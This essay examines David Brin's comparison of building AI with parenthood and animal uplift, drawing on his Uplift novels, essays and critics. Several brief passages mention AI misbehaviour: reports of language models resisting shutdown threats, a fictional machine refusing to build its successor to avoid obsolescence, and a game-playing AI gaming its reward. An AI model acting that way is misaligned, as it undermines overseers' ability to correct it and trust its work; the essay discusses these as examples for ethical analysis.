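# David Brin on raising new minds: parenthood, uplift and artificial intelligence

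## What does Brin claim about raising new minds?

David Brin, an American physicist and science fiction author, argues that humanity already knows how to make minds that may surpass it, because parents in every generation do so. A newborn is nearly helpless, but decades later it may be stronger than the people who raised it, and occasionally more brilliant than they could have imagined. Brin extends this observation to artificial intelligence and to animals that people might alter until they could reason and speak. He wrote of building AI that "there is nothing new about this endeavor" in *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) put online in August 2009.

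Brin published his first novel before finishing his doctorate in physics at the University of California, San Diego. His second, *Startide Rising*, won the Hugo and Nebula awards, and writing became his main career. In his best-known nonfiction book, *The Transparent Society* (1998), he asks whether technology will force people to choose between privacy and freedom. Much of his later writing about AI builds on the book's discussion of who gets to watch the powerful.

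Brin uses *uplift* to mean deliberately raising a less intelligent species to human-level intelligence, by genetic change and upbringing. He calls that level *sapience*, the ability to reason, argue, speak and invent as humans do. In his Uplift novels, a *patron* species raises a *client* species and is responsible for it, and the client owes the patron service for a time. Humans in the novels have uplifted chimpanzees and dolphins and work beside them, according to *David Brin on Uplift* (2009), a post on a blog about biology in science fiction. Brin uses *reciprocal accountability* to mean rivals of similar power exposing and checking one another's errors and abuses, as competing scientists or opposing lawyers do.

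### The argument in four steps

Brin has spread the argument over novels, essays and interviews. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Parents have long made minds that surpass them. In the IEET essay Brin describes each generation "creating new entities that start out less intelligent and virtually helpless", some of which grow beyond anything their makers foresaw.
2. Uplift is parenthood across species. Brin, in the introduction to a new edition of *Startide Rising*, calls it the raising of new generations "no longer limited to the parochial confines of just one species".
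3. People could bring up AIs too. Human infants become intelligent through a long, protected spell of acting on the physical world, so a machine might need a childhood as well, and might have it in a family home. Brin, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, counts this as one of six routes to AI and favours it "because we've done this sort of thing before".
4. Grown minds keep one another honest, since their makers no longer can. Brin wants many AIs, separate and of similar strength, each with a motive to expose the others. In a piece for the magazine *Reason*, Brin suggests demanding identification from AIs and then setting them against each other on our behalf, as people already do with "hypersmart organic predators called lawyers".

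Brin sometimes offers the comparison with parenthood as reassurance. In the essay on six routes, he observes that humans have raised generations of children, including adoptees, who turned out tougher and smarter than the people who raised them. He adds that "99% of the time" these children do not rise up and call for the death of all humans, "not even in their teenage years".

The 2009 essay is much less comfortable. Brin points out that parents work from a design evolution has already tested, whereas the makers of AI do all of the design themselves, "with very little help from nature or evolution". The pace is also speeding up, and he thinks it may accelerate once half-intelligent computers help design their successors. Parenthood, the old method, produces many people who are better than their ancestors and many others who sink "even into depravity". In the past this "sort of balanced out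 (amid great pain)", but Brin does not think we can risk such haphazard ratios any longer, from human or artificial heirs.

Parenthood is decent evidence that makers can live alongside minds that surpass them, because billions of parents have done so, but it is poor evidence that any particular new mind will turn out well. One per cent would be a frightening failure rate if the failures were far stronger than everybody else. Human delinquents can be kept in check because their neighbours, the police and the courts have abilities about equal to their own. In his last step, Brin tries to recreate that balance for minds that no human could restrain.

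Brin wants robots "raised with human values and culture", but later in the same essay he tells the reader "then don't rely on ethics!" and mocks the priests and sages who lectured humanity for thousands of years with little effect on its worst members. This seems odd if parenting is mostly moral instruction. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, Brin (2026) still scorns plans to teach ethical values to synthetic minds "who see innumerable counterexamples in their training sets", then recommends the tools we use to raise our biological children.

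The 2009 essay probably reconciles these claims. Brin writes that wise parents will teach new minds to say, as good scientists learn to, "I might be mistaken." He adds that this is not enough, since no mind can reliably find its own delusions. But upbringing can also give a new mind a stake in its civilization. If AIs "feel vested in a civilization that considers them 'human'", they may join in the mutual criticism by which that civilization corrects itself. On this reading, the parent's task is to raise a member of society, and the other members do the policing.

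Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI risk, doubted that an AI would care about the invitation. In a reply quoted by a blogger at the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, in *Mind Children*, he found Brin's hope somewhat anthropomorphic. He argued that humans are susceptible to such offers because they evolved in social groups over millions of years, and that no AI will be without intense study and programming. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Friendlier AI through politics* complained more rudely about people who take AIs for "elf-children that will magically absorb our 'kindness'". The Foresight blogger accepted Anissimov's premise but argued that it made little difference, because the advantages of belonging to a civilization are so great that an AI would have "no other rational choice".

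Brin's position is somewhere between the two. When he writes of AIs *feeling* vested, his argument depends on motives that Anissimov thinks they will lack. By 2016 he appealed more to their interests, telling future AIs that only a competitive and at least somewhat fair society had ever produced minds like theirs. That is a better argument against Anissimov, though it has little to do with parenthood.

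### From *Sundiver* to *AIlien Minds*

Uplift came first. Brin's first novel, *Sundiver* (1980), is a murder mystery about voyages to the Sun, and a contributor to The Ethical Spectacle credits it with defining uplift as the raising of animal species to full sapience. Other writers had imagined altered animals long before. Brin's claim to originality is narrower, and he made it in March 2009 as a guest on the futurist George Dvorsky's blog. Brin (2009), in *Will we "uplift" animals to sapiency?*, says that his predecessors always showed the new creatures in servitude, which allowed him to be the first to ask "what if we tried to do uplift ethically and well?" (He also says, "I am not a biologist.")

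Over three days of that visit, Brin moved from animals to machines. On Monday he wondered whether anyone could replicate, "in other creatures or in AI", the leap that took *Homo sapiens* from hunting and gathering to symphonies, and guessed that it may be harder than it looks. On Tuesday he scolded commenters who saw no point in uplift, saying that dolphins and chimpanzees with human-level minds might spot "many of our false assumptions and mistakes". He was already using the idea of mutual criticism, here as a reason to want new minds at all. On Wednesday he turned to AI and hoped that people who prefer decency to dogma would "teach the new gods to be pleasant. To be people."

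Brin had explicitly compared AI with human parenthood in print by August of that year, in the IEET essay. The comparison must be somewhat older, because he says in the essay that he had spoken of the same irony elsewhere. He ends the essay by calling the AIs "our godlike grandchildren", who may still care about us and keep trying to explain.

In *Too Hard For Science?*, an undated Scientific American interview by Charles Q. Choi, Brin connects children, animals and machines. Humans look outward for others to talk to but have so far heard from no one, so Brin suggests making them. He says people have always done this, each time they bring into the world "a new generation of barbarians, er, children". The joke makes some of his argument, since a child is born a stranger to the civilization it will inherit, and somebody has to let it in. AI and uplift then appear as two possible results of the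 same desire for unfamiliar company.

Brin first published his essay on six routes to AI in the journal *Axiom* in April 2016 and updated the web version in 2017. The essay describes a literal childhood for AI, with artificial brains on "little, child-like bodies" in human homes. Addressing any AI reading it, Brin predicts that the AI will "someday want kids" of its own and advises it to study what "grandma and grampa did wrong". Similarly, in his novels, a client species may later become a patron.

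Brin wrote the new introduction to *Startide Rising* after his novels had been in print for up to forty years, so around the start of the 2020s. In it he calls parenthood "the most central activity of life", presents uplift as an extension of it, and says all of this "applies equally well to AI". The tone is a little different from 2009, when he said humans could not risk mistakes in their heirs. He now expects that even makers who do almost everything right will cause pain along the way, and he hopes the new minds may view their "parents" with "tolerance and forgiveness", as most children do.

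Brin continued this theme in *Soon, Humanity Won't Be Alone in the Universe* (2022), a *Newsweek* article that opens with Frankenstein and goes back through the Golem of Prague to Adam, moulded from clay. On his blog in October 2025, Brin (2025) looked forward to AIs of the 2035 era reading his words and showing "care and restraint", as earlier generations had. These "kids", as he calls them, would consider "whose turn it is to be the grownup". He was less sure of this than he sounds. A few lines earlier he conceded that early experiments, in which researchers threatened language models with shutdown, seemed to point the other way, and he followed the hopeful sentence with Kipling's poem about machines that "can neither love nor pity nor forgive".

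Brin's book on AI, *AIlien Minds*, appeared in March 2026. In a blog post of updates to the book, Brin (2026) explains that he went straight to e-book and print on demand because his usual publishers would have taken so long that the text would be "hopelessly obsolete". In the subtitle, he offers advice "about (and for) our natural, AI, & hybrid heirs", using "heirs" for both children and machines. On his web page for the book, Brin says that the tools for a "soft landing", in which powerful AI arrives and humans are safe and still matter, already exist in how citizens deal with each other and "in how we raise our biological children".

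By this point, Brin is also drawing on precedents other than parenthood. When he writes on that page that "this has happened before", he means sudden expansions of what people can see and know, brought on by writing, printing, radio, mass media and the internet. Unlike children, these technologies don't grow up or need to be persuaded to be loyal. We can learn from these episodes how a society copes with a disruptive technology, which bears far more on his hopes for accountability than on his hopes for raising AI as children.

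### Turing, Moravec and what Brin adds

Others had thought of bringing up a machine long before Brin did. In the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation game, Alan Turing proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's, then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He hoped that a child's mind would be much easier to program. Turing was proposing a way to build an intelligent machine, and he hardly considered what the teacher might owe the pupil.

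Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the family comparison its best-known name in *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, October 1988). The Foresight blogger quoted Brin's 2009 essay at length, then said Brin was not the first to see things this way and could think of no "earlier or more influential exposition" than Moravec's.

Moravec sees these children as humanity's successors. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, Moravec describes learning as "a faster kind of evolution", which stores its results in the connections between cells instead of in DNA. Machines that learn faster still would be a small further step. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1995), Moravec says that humanity will then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something quite new, and that the machines will carry on until they have converted "coarse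 physical nature" into thought. The economist Robin Hanson later borrowed Moravec's phrase for a Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), whose subtitle urges readers to free their artificial descendants to "choose what they will become".

Brin would free them too, but he wants them to have equals who can hold them accountable. He also wants humans to remain, slower than their heirs but able to tip the balance among them. Brin adds two things to the idea of mind children. The first is this handover from a parent's authority to the scrutiny of peers, and the second is the ethics of patronage. In his work, a maker has obligations to the creature it makes, starting with the decision whether to make it at all. In *DAVID BRIN's favorite quotes*, Brin says that meddling with another species' mind might be "the most ethically fraught and worrisome decision humanity could make". Refusing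 might be the most selfish one, because it would mean saying that "we stumbled into this gift and now we refuse to share."

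## What do the Uplift novels say a maker owes the mind it makes?

In Brin's Uplift novels, a maker's obligations are legally binding. The many species of the Five Galaxies, an ancient civilization that humans stumble into, have been raising one another for perhaps three billion years. A patron gains rank with each client species it uplifts, because other clans judge it by how many clients it has and how well they turn out. The client owes its patron allegiance and labour. On his page for *The Uplift War* (1987), Brin writes that the patron "owns" the new species for 100,000 years (the quotation marks are his). After that, the client may settle worlds without supervision and look for clients of its own.

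The Galactics consider this service fair. BookWyrm's blurb for an omnibus edition calls it "modest payment for a priceless boon", but also mentions clans that exploited, destroyed or abandoned their clients. Patrons have duties too. Galactic bureaucracies called Institutes regulate uplift and settlement, and a patron guilty of gross negligence can lose its rank. In the introduction to *Startide Rising*, Brin credits the long chain of patrons and clients with helping to prevent ecological calamity between the stars, "at some cost". Clients bear much of that burden. Patrons have every reason to create more clients, and an animal that cannot yet reason cannot negotiate the terms.

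Humans had already begun to uplift chimpanzees and dolphins when they met the Galactics. This gave humans the rank of patrons and probably saved them from being handed to some older species as clients. They treat their own clients as near-equals. Neo-chimpanzees and neo-dolphins, as Brin calls the uplifted animals, have most of the civil rights that humans have, and dolphins command a starship, the *Streaker*. In *The Uplift War*, Brin remarks that few Galactic clans believe or understand how much freedom humans have given their clients.

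The Gubru, a birdlike species that invades a human colony, have clients called Kwackoo who preen Gubru officials' feathers. One official thinks of them fondly as "loyal creatures, to be allowed some minor impertinences". By contrast, Fiben Bolger, a neo-chimpanzee militia pilot in *The Uplift War*, reflects that humans "hadn't exactly brought his people up to be reverent". He thinks that if humans had wanted clients who didn't scratch themselves, they should have left chimpanzees alone. Later, itching in his spacesuit, he wonders whether humans were right to turn apes into "engineers and poets and part-time starfighters" when forest life might have suited them equally well. The books' best evidence for human patronage is probably that a client can think his own uplift was a mistake and joke about his patrons to their faces.

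### Three cases from Garth

Humans hold a lease on Garth, a damaged planet that nobody else much wanted. Fifty thousand years earlier, it went to the Bururalli, who had just finished their service to the Nahalli. The Nahalli boasted that they had turned a quarrelsome clan of carnivores into perfect citizens. Left to themselves, the Bururalli went mad and hunted down nearly every animal that could not burrow or hide. Inspectors from the Institutes arrived about a century after the slaughter began. The major clans sent a combined fleet and exterminated the Bururalli, and the Nahalli lost their status and became somebody else's clients.

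On this evidence, a maker remains answerable for a mind even after releasing it. But the penalties were unequal, since the Nahalli lost status for uplifting the Bururalli badly, while the Bururalli ceased to exist. The Bururalli's long apprenticeship had also taught the Nahalli very little about how their clients would behave without supervision.

The Bururalli also wronged minds that nobody had made yet. Galactic law protects wild species that might one day be ready for uplift, and on Garth the bigger, brighter animals were the ones that died. A passage from the novel applies this to humans, who may be the first on Earth to talk and build. Others may follow, and they may judge how well "we served, when alone we were Earth's caretakers".

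Humans had agreed not to uplift gorillas until the chimpanzees and dolphins were further along, but a few people secretly continued the work on Garth. At the climax of *The Uplift War*, the half-uplifted gorillas choose their own patrons at a ceremony. They pick the Thennanin, a stiff, conscientious and heavily armed species, over the humans. The Thennanin had been Earth's enemies, but the choice makes them allies. Humans and neo-chimpanzees are to serve as consorts, who must make sure that nobody mishandles or abuses the uplift.

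The gorillas therefore get a say in who raises them, and two other species get the job of watching. The gorillas had no say in whether their uplift should begin, because somebody had to alter them before they could make such a choice. The project also turns out very well despite being secret, which is awkward because Brin insists in his essays that nobody should do such work in secret.

The neo-chimpanzees' breeding cards make the humans look worse. The Neo-Chimpanzee Uplift Board decides how freely each chimpanzee may have children. Fiben has a blue card, which lets him join any marriage group and father children with only minimal genetic counselling. White cards rank above blue and green ones below, followed by chimpanzees on probation, whose breeding rights are limited. A respectable family has invited Fiben into its group marriage, and he can't tell whether they like him or his card.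 A review, *The Uplift War, by David Brin*, calls this a selective breeding programme that lets only the most advanced neo-chimpanzees pass on their genes.

A kind patron needs the cards about as much as a cruel one does, because improving a species by selective breeding requires somebody to decide who breeds. This weakens the comparison with parenthood, since parents do not usually get to decide which of their grown children may have children. The dolphins' position is not much better. In *Startide Rising*, humans are still looking for the right genetic mix, and some of the newer mixes make crew members dangerous to their colleagues under stress.

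Brin seems to know that the cards are a problem, because they hurt his humans when the Gubru invade. According to EBSCO's *The Uplift Sequence by David Brin*, the invaders release a gas that leaves the human population hostage or dead. The Gubru expect the chimpanzees to be docile without their patrons, but chimpanzees carry out much of the resistance. The Gubru do find collaborators, though, by playing on the resentment of chimpanzees with limited rights to breed. In the plot, at least, humans gain their clients' loyalty by giving them freedom and lose some of it by keeping control.

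### Why Brin expected a tolerant society to do better

Brin was responding to older stories of altered animals in servitude. In H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), a scientist uses surgery and torment to turn animals into parodies of people. Cordwainer Smith, an American science fiction writer of the 1950s and 1960s, imagined "underpeople", servants made from animals and treated worse than slaves. Brin also cites Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Pierre Boulle's *Planet of the Apes*. In all of these stories, he says, cruel makers earn the vengeance that follows. He respected the warning, which he sums up as "Don't be a bad dad or mom", but thought repetition had made it a cliché. In the Uplift novels, he gave the makers the morals of "modern liberal society".

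Brin's fullest explanation of why that society should do any better is *The Dogma of Otherness*, a 1986 essay that hardly mentions uplift. In it, he describes touring to promote his novel about dolphins and being asked at stop after stop how clever real dolphins are. He would explain that the psychologist Louis Herman had shown they could follow commands of four or even five elements, but that their problem-solving fell short of a human toddler's. If we wanted other minds to talk to, he said, we would have to look elsewhere "or construct them ourselves". Every audience protested that he couldn't know that, and that perhaps the tests missed the whole point of how dolphins think.

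Brin eventually decided that the protests were more interesting than the dolphins. Most societies have taught their children that theirs is the only way to do things, but his listeners had learned to assume by reflex that every voice deserves a hearing and any expert may be wrong. Brin calls this the dogma of otherness and admits to sharing it. He also enjoys its paradox, since people who insist that all cultures' assumptions are equally good are putting their own culture's assumption first. He ends by proposing that humans think of themselves as older siblings to other animals, only a little more knowledgeable but with the power and duty to guard them.

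People with this reflex would presumably make better patrons than the Gubru. But lecture audiences defending dolphins are weak evidence of how a government would treat a million neo-dolphins whose demands were expensive to meet. The reflex is also a reason to doubt uplift itself, because Brin's listeners thought dolphins had a perfectly good intelligence of their own, and people who think that may well ask why anyone should give dolphins a human kind.

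### Brin's defence of real uplift

Brin thinks people will attempt uplift. In *Will we uplift other species to sapience?* (2014), he suggests that a few dozen genes made the crucial difference in human evolution, and points to laboratory mice that learned faster with a human version of FOXP2, a gene linked to speech. Learning faster is still far from being able to talk. He also argues that uplift would be a kindness. Parrots, ravens, sea lions, elephants and apes all seem to have reached about the same level of language and tool use and then stopped, at what he calls a "glass ceiling". If getting through it is so rare, he asks, don't humans owe other species help?

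Brin himself lists objections to uplift, including that it would destroy other species' own dignity and styles of intelligence. He says he would call a halt if it did, but that a project would need only a small group of animals, whose descendants would become a new species while the old one carried on in restored habitats. In a later blog post, *Uplift, evolution, biotech... and Yuval Harari's worries* (2019), he adds that neo-dolphins could use their political power to speak up for their wild cousins. This is a good answer to the fear of losing dolphins, but it does less for the particular dolphins whose descendants the project would change.

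Brin responds to the charge that uplift is playing god by asking why people call it typical human arrogance and never "typical human generosity". He then jokes that the uplifted species' teenagers will complain that they never asked to be this smart. He concedes a fair amount with that joke, because a gift can be generous even if the recipient didn't want it.

Rob H., a reader of the blog, raised an obligation that Brin had left out. Dogs live about twelve years, so an uplifted dog might spend half its life learning the basics and then grow old, knowing that its human friends would live for decades more. He thought people should lengthen animals' lives before making them cleverer. Brin answered that doubling a dog's lifespan would be much easier than doubling ours.

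Brin draws his argument against secrecy from the novels of Michael Crichton, the author of *Jurassic Park*. He thinks readers take the wrong moral from Crichton's disasters, which happen because people do new things in secret. Rules currently forbid inserting such genes into apes, but Brin expects somebody to try anyway, and would rather they worked in the open under "relentless criticism by opponents". Working in public would probably expose some cruelty and mistakes. It is a weaker argument for starting the work, because an open programme might not replace the secret ones and could easily teach the people running them how to proceed.

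### Would the dolphins volunteer?

In 2019 Brin said that however careful the makers are, the first few dozen generations of an uplifted species will go through awkward failures, and some of them will suffer. He called this the only argument against uplift that stands up to scrutiny. He answers it with the view of Jonas Salk, who developed the first successful polio vaccine, that our purpose is to be good ancestors. Dolphin parents already make sacrifices for their young, Brin writes, and "I think they would volunteer" if they could envision what their descendants might become.

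That "if" matters, because a dolphin able to picture its descendants crossing alien seas would already have the mind that the project is supposed to produce. The volunteers would also be the wrong individuals. A parent who goes hungry for a child accepts the hardship for itself, whereas these parents would be committing their children and grandchildren to hardship for the sake of some much later generation. Salk's ideal is admirable in people who choose it, but less clearly so when one species chooses it for another.

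Brin could reply that no child consents to being born, and that we don't think parents wicked for having one. That seems to me the best defence available, but accepting it means holding makers to a higher standard than he does. Parents can usually expect their child to have a decent life of its own, and they don't justify a miserable one by saying that their descendants will flourish in a thousand years. By the same standard, a patron should create a generation, even an early one, only if its members can expect lives worth living for themselves, however good the final outcome would be.

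George Dvorsky, the futurist who lent Brin his blog in 2009, has tried to treat consent more formally. Dvorsky (2006) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would agree to if they didn't know which place in society they would occupy. Dvorsky extends the question to animals and argues that uplift technology would be a new "primary good", Rawls's term for something anyone would want whatever else they wanted, so justice would require sharing it with the cleverest animals. He also warns that uplift would lead to abuse unless the law first recognized some animals as persons. But someone choosing without knowing their place might turn out to be a third-generation uplifted dolphin with a half-finished brain. Rawls expected people in that position to guard above all against the worst outcome, so his method may count against the early stages of uplift.

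### Captives, colonies and heroes

Paul Graham Raven gave the bluntest reply to Dvorsky in Futurismic's *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* (2011), which addresses real uplift and does not discuss Brin's novels. Raven argues that people who want legal personhood for apes face a dilemma over uplift. If apes are persons, they have a right not to be remade without their consent. If they aren't, the people who want to uplift them are merely assuming that the human way of being is better. And since nobody can explain uplift to an ape beforehand, nobody can find out whether it was welcome until afterwards.

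Raven also expects that uplifted apes would live in "slavery to science" at best, as curiosities and objects of pity, because humans still deny one another full rights on grounds of race, class and gender. He compares uplift to colonialism, writing that colonizers also said they were acting out of compassion, and that exploitation followed their intervention. He would be more favorable to tools that apes could choose whether to use, such as brain-boosting headsets left for them to find.

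Brin responded to the "colonialism" charge in 2019. He wrote that the people who make it are examples of a new maturity that lets humanity face its old mistakes, and so they show why we "may be (almost) ready". The reply is clever, but I doubt it is enough. Empires had eloquent critics at home, often for generations, and carried on. It matters more whether the critics of an uplift project could stop it, and Brin's answer leaves that open. His own novel is not entirely reassuring either, since a board still decides which chimpanzees may have children after centuries of friendly human patronage.

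The literary scholar Sherryl Vint (2007), in *Animals and Animality from the Island of Doctor Moreau*, questions how equal the partnership is between humans and the species they uplift. She recognizes that Brin's stories challenge the habit of ranking humans above all other animals, but finds that humans remain the central heroes. Neo-chimpanzees and neo-dolphins can lose their powers of speech under stress, and the chimpanzees are ashamed when it happens, while the humans never regress in this way. The clients' standing depends on how well they continue to resemble their makers. Brin's publicity somewhat supports her reading. *David Brin's worlds of Uplift* quotes the critic John Clute, who describes humanity in these books as clawing its way "into pole position" and mentions its new partners in parentheses. However, the neo-chimpanzee Fiben is one of the heroes of *The Uplift War*, and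 Brin gives him many of the best lines.

### Where the novels leave machines

In 2014 Brin thought that AI "might be possible" and that uplifted animals were "very likely". AI has come first, but the novels' patron-client system doesn't directly apply to it, because the system covers only oxygen-breathing species. Machine life is a separate order, as hydrogen-breathing life is, and the oxygen-breathing clans traditionally have little to do with machines. In *Startide Rising*, a self-aware computer called the Niss debates the morality of Galactic uplift with Gillian Baskin, one of the human leaders, although the system doesn't cover minds like its own.

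Brin connects uplift to AI outside the novels. On his page about the series, he calls AI one way of gaining "wise partners" and explains that the novels take the other way, through animals. In his essays and introductions, he claims that the same ethics holds for AI. The novels contain no Galactic law on how long a machine should serve its makers, or what should happen to a company that raises one negligently.

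## Could an AI be raised as a child is raised?

Brin has a plan for bringing up a machine, something the Galactics have no rules for. In an essay, he describes six routes to AI. The first five are hand-built logic and knowledge, networks that learn or evolve, intelligence that emerges unplanned from many simpler systems, copies of the human brain, and improvements to existing brains, which include uplift. The sixth is an *embodied childhood*, a long period in which a new mind has a body and is cared for while it learns by acting in the physical world. Brin says researchers mention this route least, although it is the only one that has demonstrably produced intelligence, "maybe twenty billion times".

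### A body and a home

Brin starts with an oddity of human evolution. In the last million years or so, the capacity of the human skull roughly doubled, lifespan doubled or perhaps even tripled, and childhood lengthened too. The longer childhood was a heavy burden, because a baby does little except suck and cry for a year, and a child needs about twelve years to become even marginally adult, by which time most mammals of our size are already declining. Longer lives eased the burden by supplying grandparents, who could look after children and remember useful things.

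Brin thinks only sapience could have been worth so much trouble. In his account, babies are born nearly blank and learn less from their parents' careful teaching than from "batting at the world, crawling, walking, running, falling and so on", while adults keep them alive. He wonders whether the other five routes might produce only half-made minds, which would need the same treatment before they were very useful. If so, their makers should give them small bodies and foster them with human families.

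Brin expects this to happen anyway as families with children buy robotic toys, then android nannies, then playmates, and eventually "brothers and sisters". The robots would call themselves human, though they would be "largely metal, plastic and silicon". They could wander the ocean floor or switch themselves off for long space voyages. Brin supposes that our envy would satisfy them, so they "won't need to crush us".

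Brin cites his novel *Existence* (2012), set around 2050, as one portrayal of robots fostered in human homes. On his page of shorter fiction, he describes an interlude from the novel as being about "how we will keep our 'machine mind' offspring loyal to us humans". Parents may hope for loyalty from their grown children, but in the Uplift novels clients owe it to their patrons.

A foster family might also struggle to tell how its robot was turning out. Human parents judge this partly from a child's face and voice, but in the same essay Brin warns that companies will train robots on millions of conversations until only sociopaths can resist their expressions. He sees some good in this, since machines may have to mimic our values before they can learn them. But the family would be raising a child that a company had designed to win their affection, and the company would profit from that affection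 whether or not the robot had learned the values it mimicked.

### Does a mind need a childhood to be capable?

Brin suggests that a mind may need a childhood to become fully capable, and that a good upbringing will make a powerful mind safe to live with. Either claim could be true without the other, since a machine could be brilliant without any childhood, or have a good one and still be dangerous.

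Brin put the claim about capability as a question, and events in 2026 have answered much of it. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. None of the agents had a body or a childhood. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the result settled one of the six Millennium Prize problems still open, and that a formal check in the programming language Lean supports the proof. The work took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

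So Brin was wrong to suspect that the abilities of such minds "aren't of any real use until they go out into the world". A weaker version of his idea may survive. In "How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence", an *LA Review of Books* interview that Belshaw quotes at length, Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, asks what a mind can learn "just from transmission", meaning from information other people supply, and what it can learn only by exploring. Language models learn from the writing of people who did crawl and fall over, so in a sense they benefit from our childhoods secondhand. Mathematics probably suits this kind of learning unusually well, because centuries of it exist in writing and a computer can check the answer. It would be rash to assume that a model could learn to look after a toddler the same way.

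In Ted Chiang's novella "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", human caretakers raise digital creatures called digients from birth to adolescence, and the digients play in the physical world by wearing a robot suit. The philosopher Catherine Stinson uses the story in *Raising an AI Teenager* to argue that human-level AI would need senses, a body and company. The chapter dates from the time of GPT-4, and its remark that language models "can parrot information, but can't actually do much" is out of date. Ana, one of Chiang's caretakers, makes a claim about common sense that has held up better, though a proof about fluids doesn't settle it. She thinks that if common sense comes from twenty years in the world, it will take twenty years to produce, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible".

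It also doesn't settle whether the models are sapient. They seem to do fairly well if sapience is the ability to reason, argue, speak and invent. But in Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from his 2026 book, Brin reports cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's view that large language models cannot be called sapient at all. Brin also worries about a "not-cognizant but brilliantly effective" system that does harm by obeying, like a self-driving car that runs over pedestrians because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible. He evidently thinks a system can be brilliant without being sapient. That distinction protects his idea from anything OpenAI might prove, but it also makes it hard to say how a foster family would know that its robot had become sapient.

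*Existence* does offer a test, which it calls the Mauldin Test. In a passage Brin reprints in the essay, one character argues that a truly intelligent machine might suddenly refuse to design its own successor, because it would rather not become obsolete. It would want to slow things down: "Enough to live. Just live." The test fits awkwardly with the rest of Brin's thinking, since human parents fail it by making their own successors on purpose, and Brin admires them for doing so.

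### Ninety-nine per cent of how many?

Brin supports his claim that upbringing makes minds safe by saying that 99% of children never turn on humanity. He means the figure as a joke and does no arithmetic with it, but working through some invented numbers shows that a lot depends on how many minds anybody actually raises.

Suppose that 1% of artificial minds turn out badly, however carefully people raise them. If a million families each raise one robot, and the failures are independent, there will be about 10,000 bad robots and 990,000 good ones. The number of bad ones will rarely differ from 10,000 by more than a couple of hundred. If one family instead raises one robot and the manufacturer copies it a million times, there is a 99% chance that none of the robots will be bad and a 1% chance that they all will be, leaving no good ones to help.

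The average number of bad robots is 10,000 in both cases, but the risks differ greatly. A society may be able to cope with a steady 1% of delinquents, as ours does, but a 1% chance that every robot is delinquent puts the whole society at risk. A middle course would be to raise a hundred robots separately and copy each 10,000 times. There would be roughly a 63% chance of at least one bad batch, but the good robots would almost certainly outnumber the bad ones by a wide margin.

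Brin asks for robots to be raised "physically and individually as human children". For safety, "individually" matters more than "physically", because he wants separate minds mainly so that they can check one another. Current practice is much closer to copying a single robot. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes all ran on one model, so they presumably all shared its flaws.

A robot childhood might not change this. If a company spent twenty years fostering a single robot and it turned out very well, the company could copy it overnight and would have little reason to raise another from infancy. Brin likes the sixth route partly because it is slow, which gives people time to adjust, but only the first robot would take twenty years.

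One advantage of copying is that a manufacturer, unlike a parent, can test a mind as hard as it likes before making the second one. The 1% in the example could then be much lower, provided that the tests reveal how the mind will behave outside the laboratory.

### What children bring with them

Another difficulty with the 99% is that all of those children were human. Brin mentions adoptees, presumably to show that parents don't need to share genes with a child to raise it well. But an adopted child still inherits human instincts. Human history can't show how much of a child's good behaviour comes from upbringing, because nobody has tried the same upbringing on a mind without those instincts.

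Raising a child seems to depend heavily on those instincts. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes experiments by the psychologist Felix Warneken in which eighteen-month-olds watched an adult reach for something too far away, or try to open a door with full hands. The children helped without being asked. Children do this years before they can pass a standard test of whether they understand other people's beliefs, and more readily than our nearest primate relatives do. Christian concludes that the urge to help is "more or less hardwired", so the parents of a toddler are teaching somebody who already wants to join in.

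Michael Anissimov warned Brin that a machine might lack the "motivational architecture" for this unless people worked hard to build it in. The Foresight Institute blogger replied that the advantages of civilization would be enough. That may be true, but it is an argument about incentives, not upbringing. It would apply equally to an AI that nobody had raised, and it would stop applying to a well-raised one once the AI could take what it wanted from civilization without belonging to it. People call grown children well brought up when they behave decently even though they could get away with worse, so for parenting to add anything to incentives, it has to keep the AI behaving decently even then.

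Since Anissimov wrote in 2009, developers have put a great deal of study and programming into making AIs agreeable. Christian explains the method behind ChatGPT, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Paid workers compare two answers and choose the one they prefer. Engineers use many of these choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the AI to produce answers that score well. DeepMind and OpenAI first used the technique in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which took a few hundred comparisons and about an hour.

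Parents use rewards too, and Christian has found some who regretted it. The economist Joshua Gans offered his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, then discovered that she was force-feeding him water. OpenAI trained an AI to score points in a boat-racing game, and it left the course to circle a harbour endlessly, collecting power-ups. Christian considers these essentially the same mistake. But Gans also dealt with his daughter in many other ways. Christian writes that for a parent, a reward is usually a short-term tactic for wider aims, and certainly not the foundation of care. A model trained by reward has much less of a relationship to make up for a badly designed reward.

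### Who are the parents?

Paid strangers choosing between pairs of answers don't much resemble a family. De Kai, a pioneer of online translation, argues in his book *Raising AI* that we are all AI's parents, because AI copies what people do as children copy their parents. He urges readers to raise the algorithms behind their feeds by liking a wider variety of posts, and to form parent-teacher associations for dealing with technology companies.

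*Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a 2026 review, accepts the comparison with parenthood but rejects the idea that users are the parents. Children also copy their classmates and neighbours, the reviewer points out, but nobody thinks this makes a neighbour a parent. A parent takes responsibility for a child, controls its early surroundings and shapes its values before it goes out into the world. Users can do none of this, and their likes change what they see far more than how the system behaves.

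The reviewer assigns the family roles differently. Research scientists resemble evolution because they determine what kinds of mind are possible. The engineers who train a model are its early parents, the companies that deploy it are its later parents, and its users are the community it moves through. Regulators resemble child protection services, which step in when parents fail and which the reviewer describes as underfunded, inconsistent and sometimes harmful.

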